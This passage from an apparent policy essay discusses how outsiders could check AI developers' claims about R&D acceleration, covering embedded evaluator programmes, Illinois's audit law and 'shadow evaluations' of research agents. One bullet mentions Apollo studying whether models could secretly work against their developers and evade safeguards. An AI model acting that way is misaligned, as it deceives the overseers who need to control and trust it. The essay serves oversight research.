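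OpenAI already does some of this for other purposes. When it updated some of its alignment tests in September, it reran Astra on the new versions and added the results to the card. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied what METR calls a "Codex harness setup guide for third-party assessors". Sharing that guide with people who build public task sets would be an easy first step, although the guide may not describe the harness OpenAI uses for research debugging.

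Developers have good reasons to withhold some of this material. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that other information, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the company's heavy redaction of METR's study in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up could show others how to go faster and so increase the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

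That argument is strong for training methods but much weaker for a grid of passes and failures on 41 unnamed bugs, which would not help a rival train anything. Task labels fall in between. The label "reinforcement learning" is harmless, but the name of an unannounced project isn't, so broad categories would be a sensible compromise. Calibration also has a drawback of its own: if outsiders proved that a public task set tracks research ability, every AI company would have a better target to train on. Keeping half the tasks private would reduce that problem but not remove it.

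### Who could supply the data

The developer has all the data and could publish it soonest, but voluntary disclosure is uneven. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, it announced that Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, saving researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, note that the 81-page system card doesn't mention this. A better example is OpenAI's later release of data on its models' perplexity (a measure of how well they predict text) over time, which Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

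An evaluator working inside the company could avoid much of the confidentiality problem, because the private tasks would stay in-house. The evaluator could run the public tasks in the internal harness on every scored model, fit the line, and publish only its coefficients, the prediction interval and the leave-one-out misses.

METR has already had access to similar data at Anthropic, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material.

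Private data can change an outsider's view of a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on an unpublished version of that report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

McCandlish describes the acceleration study as separate from Anthropic's newer commitment to embedded evaluators. In October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" under that commitment and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic didn't promise task-level results or matched public runs in the announcement.

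OpenAI's programme is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their assignments:

- Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the size of the project as six people for four months.
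- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
- Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests, in what Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes as a six-week pilot.

None of these assignments, as described, includes research debugging or the other self-improvement tests. The assessors can see source code and evaluation data where their work requires it, so OpenAI could add calibration without creating a new kind of access.

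Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised employee-like access in September, and Mowshowitz argues that the programme falls short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, makes the same complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She says that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. For calibration, access to messages matters less than the right to run tests and publish the results.

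Evaluators' publication rights vary. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. Apollo has negotiated the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. An evaluator who fits a conversion would need at least the same right, plus an agreement before the first run that the developer can't block an unwelcome result. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising assessments around specific safety claims that evaluators try to verify or disprove. Apollo had scheming in mind, but an evaluator could check a claim such as "Astra fixed 32 of 41 bugs under these settings" in the same way.

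An auditor required by law wouldn't depend on the company's goodwill. In 2026, Illinois passed the first such requirement in the United States, SB 315. The law's main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ operations (Cooley, 2026). These companies must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

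According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the audit covers compliance with the Act and the company's internal controls for compliance. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes it more broadly, as an examination of model risks and mitigations. Neither describes a requirement for the auditor to rerun capability tests or run public tasks.

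Latham & Watkins, another law firm, notes that the company must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, though it can restrict copying and note-taking to protect trade secrets. But the company has to publish only a "high-level summary" within 30 days, and DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. An auditor might confirm that a company ran the tests its safety framework calls for, which would make the internal scores more trustworthy, but outsiders still wouldn't have the data for a conversion.

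Embedded evaluators are therefore the most promising route for now, provided that a developer agrees to add the public tasks to their assignment.

### Shadow evaluations as another target

Even with a perfect conversion to OpenAI's debugging test, we would learn little about the less mechanical side of research. Toner and colleagues distinguish the engineering tasks described earlier from a research scientist's work, such as forming hypotheses, designing experiments and interpreting unexpected results. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on this kind of work in "shadow evaluations". An agent receives the central question of an unpublished paper, but not the paper or its findings, and writes its own paper. The original authors then grade it as they would a conference submission.

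They took one task from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The first task was to find out whether changes to a language model's weights could separate, measure and control its personality traits. The second was to build a detector that would warn when TabPFN, a model for data in tables, was becoming less accurate on new data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, with $3,000 of model use, rented GPUs and full internet access.

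The authors rejected both papers, scoring the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6. But the agents did all the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and fixing almost every technical problem themselves. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents' early hypotheses resembled the authors', but the agents responded poorly when their first experiments failed. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The TabPFN agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, one of the authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap". AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out serious weaknesses, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.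 Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unused.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw many of the same failures. This agent had the opposite budgeting problem, using up its $3,000 in just over two days.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. The results are still useful evidence that an agent can pass the engineering part of a project and fail the rest, which a pass rate on pull requests would not show.

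Nobody could fit a conversion to these results, because both grades are near the bottom of the scale and the authors graded only one model's papers. A larger set would be expensive. If authors would accept 20% of an agent's papers, measuring that rate to within 10 percentage points would take about 60 papers. At $3,000 each, that is roughly $180,000 of model use, and each paper would also need days of expert review. Using the full six-point scale instead of accept or reject would probably reduce the number of papers needed.

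Outsiders can run shadow evaluations without any developer's private data if researchers share unpublished questions. A developer could also run them on its own unpublished projects, with its own staff as graders, and publish only the grades. Outsiders could then compare those grades with the ones from university papers.
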